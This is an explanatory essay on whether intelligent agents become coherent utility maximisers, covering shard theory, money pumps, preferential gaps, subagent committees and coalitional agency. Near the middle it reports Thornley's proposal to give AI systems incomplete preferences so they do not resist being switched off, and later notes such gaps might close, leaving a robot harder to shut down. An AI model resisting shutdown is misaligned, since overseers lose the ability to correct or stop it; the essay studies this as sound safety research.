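The defenders mostly rely on shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 to explain where human values come from. A shard is an influence on decisions that grew out of past rewards and is stronger in some situations than in others. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward centre, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Eventually the person has a friendship shard, which affects what they do when friends are nearby or on their mind.

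A shard can involve planning. *Shard Theory*, an essay on whether the theory is true of humans, retells Pope and Turner's story of a baby who likes juice. The baby learns to grab the juice pouch, then to move around looking for it, and then to work out where it might be. Pope and Turner conclude that our values are collections of habits like these, activated by different situations, and that our genes supply only crude reward circuitry. They make the contentious assumption that experience wires most of the brain.

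Shards can work against each other. Suppose a woman's friendship shard has a strength of 8 in the café where she meets her friends and 3 at the office, and her work shard has the reverse. She has planned a trip with friends for her one free Saturday. At the office, she pays $1 to cancel the trip and book a desk for that day instead. In the café that evening, she pays $1 to cancel the desk and rejoin the trip. If she does this every day for five working days, she spends $10 and ends up with the same plans she had on Monday morning.

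### Would you take the pill?

In *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), the pseudonymous forum writer DragonGod used shard theory to argue that intelligence does not tend towards strong coherence. The argument, with a clarification DragonGod added in the comments, has four steps.

1. Nobody knows how to design a sophisticated intelligence by hand. Evolution and machine learning both find such systems by searching, and keep whatever performs well.
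2. This kind of search produces values like shards, which are ways of thinking that went along with success in the past.
3. An agent with such values would refuse to become a strict utility maximiser, because the change would destroy much of what it values.
4. So intelligent systems don't start out strongly coherent, and they don't become so.

To support the second step, DragonGod points to fear, play, friendship and love. These helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but people and other mammals value them for their own sake. This is good evidence that selection can produce many values instead of one, but weaker evidence against utility functions, since a single function can include friendship and play as separate terms.

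For the third step, DragonGod asks whether you would take a pill that made you maximise a simple utility function. Someone who values friends, music and fairness has an obvious reason to refuse a pill that would make them care only about happiness. They have much less reason to refuse if the function is complicated enough to preserve all their values and the pill removes only the contradictions, and the woman with the free Saturday might be glad to take such a pill.

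DragonGod answers that values depend on context, so no fixed set of weights could preserve them. But values can depend on context and still be coherent. Grace imagines a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. If it cares which day it gets the ball, it has no conflict to resolve. The woman is different because both her shards are about the same Saturday, and where she is when she thinks about it doesn't change the day.

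A commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* points out that agents could keep their own values unchanged and still build a strict maximiser. DragonGod replies that we wouldn't know how to build a competent one. The commenter thinks someone could learn how, because you can always put a mind inside a loop that scores its plans against a fixed goal, even if this is inefficient and usually a bad idea. DragonGod's argument depends on nobody doing this successfully, but it gives no strong reason to think nobody will.

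Critics have also argued that the parts of a mind that cooperate would gradually take over from those that don't. If four of a man's motives favour saving for a house while two others pull in opposite directions and cancel out, the four get much more done and might come to control his behaviour. But according to shard theory, a motive grows when reward follows it, whether or not it achieves its aim. Each friendly smile would strengthen his liking for company, even on evenings out that delayed his saving. The four motives that agree at the bank may also disagree in a restaurant. And conflict isn't always a handicap, since the simulated agents with separate networks for four needs coped at least as well as those with one combined reward.

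### Three cents a lap

The best-known argument on the other side is the money pump, which the fruit-seller used on the customer with circular preferences. AI Impacts uses the same three fruits. Suppose an agent with those preferences starts with an apple and a dollar, and will pay one cent for any swap it likes.

1. It pays a cent to swap the apple for a quince.
2. It pays a cent to swap the quince for a pear.
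3. It pays a cent to swap the pear for an apple.

It now has an apple and 97 cents. After 33 laps it has an apple and one cent. The agent prefers any of these fruits to nothing, and it could have spent the money on fruit, so it has lost something it wanted and got nothing in return.

The danger of losing money doesn't change an agent by itself. AI Impacts lists roughly four conditions for that:

- The agent can detect the inconsistency, which is difficult if it depends on how hundreds of preferences fit together.
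- The likely loss is big enough to be worth its attention.
- The agent treats the loss as a reason to change. It might decide instead that losing three cents is fine, since it approved of every swap.
- The agent is able to change its preferences.

The woman who spent $10 on her Saturday probably meets all four once she reads her bank statement. She might decide to see her friends on alternate Saturdays and work on the others, which would stop the waste without making her maximise a single function in every part of her life. Another commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* expects shards in general to develop like this, learning not to get in each other's way. The agent would remove the conflicts it notices and cares about, but it would never want to become a maximiser overall because that would go against its existing preferences.

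Grace argues that the pressure towards coherence is real. An agent can reform itself, its makers or its training can reform it, or more coherent agents can outcompete it. She replied to Shah that this pressure depends on an agent's actual preferences, and illustrates this with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will let the other choose. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second couple to eventually settle their argument and drive off.

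Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less access than the original $5 membership gave. The program might have wanted this sequence of purchases. But if it wants both a good membership and to save money, and weighs the two differently each time, both the program and its user have a reason to fix the inconsistency.

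Grace expects most repairs to an agent's conflicting preferences to change little else about it. Suppose an agent has not settled whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls, fifteen, or something in between. If it trades a red ball for ten blue ones and later gives fifteen to get it back, it has lost five blue balls. It is more likely to settle on a value of about twelve than to develop an unrelated new desire. So she thinks that coherence usually makes agents pursue their existing goals more effectively.

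A repair can also fail. In her later essay, Grace describes an agent with the preferences

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides that they are equally good. Its preferences are now

apples > bananas = oranges = pears > apples

which are still circular. If it pays a cent for each swap it prefers and makes equal swaps for free, it used to lose three cents a lap and now loses two. Grace guesses that failures like this are less common than repairs that work, but she doesn't know.

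Nobody knows how strong the pressure to become coherent is, either. Grace notes that people still choose inconsistently between gambles like the ones Kahneman and Tversky offered, even though the pressure could have acted on us for hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that this is weak evidence about AI, because computers have quickly mastered some things that took us that long, and because hypocrisy may have been useful to social animals. A machine that can inspect and rewrite its own preferences would find it much easier than we do to make them consistent.

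### Avoiding losses without a utility function

Some writers go further than Grace and claim that theorems settle the question. They say the theorems prove that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to make choices that are worse by its own standards than others it could have made. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found none with that conclusion.

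Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about which preferences a utility function can represent, and doesn't involve losses. The "Dutch book" theorems are about guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem is about policies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

A critic of *There are no coherence theorems* objected that one could equally say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because those also need assumptions. Thornley replied that he had used earlier writers' definition of a coherence theorem. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, by another forum writer, makes the disputed claim more precise and proves that it is false in general. The argument about names matters less than the assumption Thornley identified, completeness.

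Completeness rules out what he calls preferential gaps. If you are indifferent between two pots containing ten dollars each, adding a dollar to one pot makes you prefer it. But suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and prefer neither. Adding a dollar to the egg may still leave you with no preference. If so, you have a preferential gap between the two and are not indifferent.

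A gap in your preferences seems to let someone take advantage of you. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar, and someone offers you the album in exchange. You don't prefer what you have, so you might accept. Then they offer you the egg without the dollar for the album. You might accept that too, and you would have lost a dollar. Thornley points out that your preferences didn't require you to accept both offers. He suggests a rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, once you have given up the egg with the dollar, you refuse the egg without it and keep the album. He argues that if an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices, the rule protects it from every money pump aimed at its gaps and never makes it act against a preference.

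To follow the rule, the agent has to remember what it turned down. Someone holding the album who has never owned the egg may accept the egg, while someone who gave up the egg and a dollar to get the album refuses the egg. An observer who saw only the album and the offer couldn't explain the difference with a fixed ranking of the album and the egg.

Gaps might also be useful. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proposes training AI systems to have incomplete preferences so that they are useful but don't resist being switched off. Suppose a cleaning robot has a gap between running until tonight and running until next week, but prefers more cleaning to less in either case. It then has no reason to put any effort into keeping people away from the switch, even if the longer run included a little extra cleaning. A utility function could make the two runs exactly equal, but then any small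 advantage would make the robot prefer one of them, whereas a gap can remain despite such advantages.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) attacks other parts of the argument. He suspects that a money pump for completeness does work if we only want to predict what an AI will do. But nobody has found a money pump for continuity, the axiom that the rescue service broke. Each penny the service spends reduces risk, so its spending isn't a guaranteed loss, though some people would call it extravagant.

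Bales also doubts that advanced AI would remove every weakness of this kind. Company boards face fierce competition, but many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose three directors have these rankings:

- Alice: Z, then X, then Y
- Bob: X, then Y, then Z
- Carol: Y, then Z, then X

A three-member board can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards like this survive, presumably because few people can exploit their circular preferences or because voting has other advantages. A swindler also has easier methods, such as fraud, threats and better information about the stock market, which work even on coherent victims. An AI might therefore gain more from studying finance than from looking for circles in its preferences.

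Bales gives the example of an AI that builds its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and designs a successor with the same preferences except that it prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, which the original AI would see as paying to get something worse. This supports DragonGod's third step, since an agent may have a reason to keep even a circular preference. The reason isn't decisive, because the original AI also wastes money every time it trades round the circle.

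Bales concludes that the pressure is more likely to make AI systems approximately maximise utility than to make them strongly coherent. They would do so mainly in situations that they often meet and where someone might exploit them. A fruit-trading program would probably learn consistent prices for pears and quinces, but it might never settle how many quinces a friendship is worth.

### A committee with vetoes

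Thornley's rule shows how one agent can cope with a gap in its preferences. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth explains how several motives might create such a gap. An example is a two-person committee choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto any change. They won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, but they would swap either for a pizza with both.

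Nobody can money-pump this committee, because it accepts a trade only if no member's utility falls, so no series of trades can leave it with the same pizza and less cash. But it has no utility function over toppings, because it keeps whichever of pepperoni and mushroom it already has without being indifferent between them. Wentworth says that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options, and that the smallest number of members needed is the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas.

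Committees also represent preferences that depend on the past well. In Wentworth's example, someone prefers New York to Boston if they came from Washington, but Boston to New York if they came from Philadelphia. You can treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states, but the traveller can't swap one for the other and so has no preference between them.

A market's choices can depend on hidden history in the same way, because past events change how wealth is distributed among its traders. Suppose one trader spends everything on apples, another spends everything on pears, and each fruit costs $1. If the first has $70 and the second $30, the market buys 70 apples and 30 pears. If the first trader then loses a $40 bet to the second, the market buys 30 apples and 70 pears. Prices and total wealth haven't changed, so no single utility function over fruit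 explains both purchases unless it assigns them equal utility.

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind, after the AI safety researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that the members of such a committee would do better to make a deal. He and David Lorell explain why in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), with these utilities:

| Pizza | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
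| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Wentworth vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Suppose that half the time they start with mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and half the time they start with anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. With both vetoes in force, Wentworth gets an average of 1.5 and Lorell gets 2. If both give up these vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, so Wentworth gets an average of 2 and Lorell gets 2.5.

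The deal needs adjusting if one offer is more common than the other. Suppose they start with mushroom only a quarter of the time. If both gave up their vetoes completely, Lorell's average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. So they roll a die when they sign, and Lorell gives up his veto only if it lands on 1 or 2. They then still get anchovy three-quarters of the time, but get pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. Wentworth's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5, and Lorell's from 2.5 to 2.75.

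However the die lands, a single utility function now fits their joint choices. They either prefer pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom, or rank pepperoni and anchovy equal second behind sausage. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of utility maximisers has an incentive to become a single one. If the same is true of an agent's motives, gaps in its preferences would tend to close, and Thornley's robot might not stay easy to switch off.

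They also list problems with the argument. It assumes that the members agree about which offers to expect. It doesn't account for the possibility that they would accept a worse pizza now to trade it for a better one later. It also requires the members to keep their promises after the die has landed, when one of them may regret signing.

An agent might get the same benefits without closing the gaps in its preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a rule that makes an agent compare whole plans instead of single trades, so that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. In the pizza case, an agent could plan to accept both swaps because together they replace mushroom with pepperoni, without ever deciding whether anchovy is better than mushroom. A commenter on the paper objects that the agent then just closes all its gaps at the first moment. That seems partly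 right. Once the agent has chosen a plan, it may behave much like an agent with a complete ranking, but its preferences would still have allowed a different plan.

### Coalitions

Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) proposes a looser structure than either a committee with vetoes or a single maximiser. It treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests. The agent also has a goal of making its other goals simpler and more systematic, and the result depends on how all these goals bargain. A goal that gained influence early can keep it even after other goals have become much more sophisticated. Ngo says his own childhood goals still affect what he does. On this view, an agent becomes a strict maximiser only if its goal of being systematic has unlimited bargaining power.

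Ngo draws on the mathematician Scott Garrabrant's argument that agents who bargain with each other needn't end up with preferences that satisfy independence. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and form a group that maximises a weighted average of the number of slices they get. As with the courier's routes, no weights make the group prefer a compromise to giving one of them all the cake. Unequal weights give all the cake to one person, and equal weights leave the group indifferent, so the smallest bribe could lead to the same result.

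The fruit shopper's formula would again select the compromise, but no compromise is available if there is only one slice and nobody can cut it. Most people would then want to toss a coin. If giving the slice to Alice and giving it to Bob are equally good, independence rules out preferring the coin toss, because a mixture of two equally good outcomes can't be better than either. A coalition can prefer it anyway, because its members agreed to be fair to each other. A utility function over histories could also rank the coin toss higher, by giving more value to histories that include one, so the coin toss is a problem only for a function that depends on how many slices each person gets and not on how they got them.

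Ngo recognises that nobody outside the agent enforces a coalition's internal agreements, and that a later version of the agent may have to give up a great deal to keep an old promise. He tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its earlier promises has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. He also worries that a coalition will become slow and dysfunctional if every subagent has a say in every decision, as large organisations often do.

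In later work, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) study when every member benefits from joining. They describe each member by the probabilities it gives to the possible outcomes, assuming that an agent predicts what it is trying to bring about. A member's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The members can be combined either by averaging their probabilities or by logarithmic pooling, which raises each member's probabilities to the power of that member's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

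Suppose two members with equal weights are planning a holiday.

| Destination | First member | Second member | Average | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 8% | 2% | 5% | 4.1% |
| Lake | 90% | 90% | 90% | 91.8% |
| Mountains | 2% | 8% | 5% | 4.1% |

On its own, each member has an expected utility of −0.375. Averaging lowers this to −0.417, because each member's least favourite destination becomes more likely. Logarithmic pooling raises it to −0.360, because it multiplies the members' probabilities, so a destination that either member strongly dislikes stays unlikely. Lee and colleagues proved that averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off. They proved the same for logarithmic pooling when there are only two outcomes. With three or more, logarithmic pooling can make every member better off.

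This result fits Wentworth and Lorell's argument better than the idea of a permanent coalition. The logarithm of a pooled probability is the weighted average of the members' utilities, apart from a constant, so a pooled group has a single utility function. But Lee and colleagues also constructed groups in which no choice of positive weights makes every member better off. If an agent's motives formed such a group, at least one would gain nothing from this kind of merger, whatever the weights, and so would have no incentive to join it.
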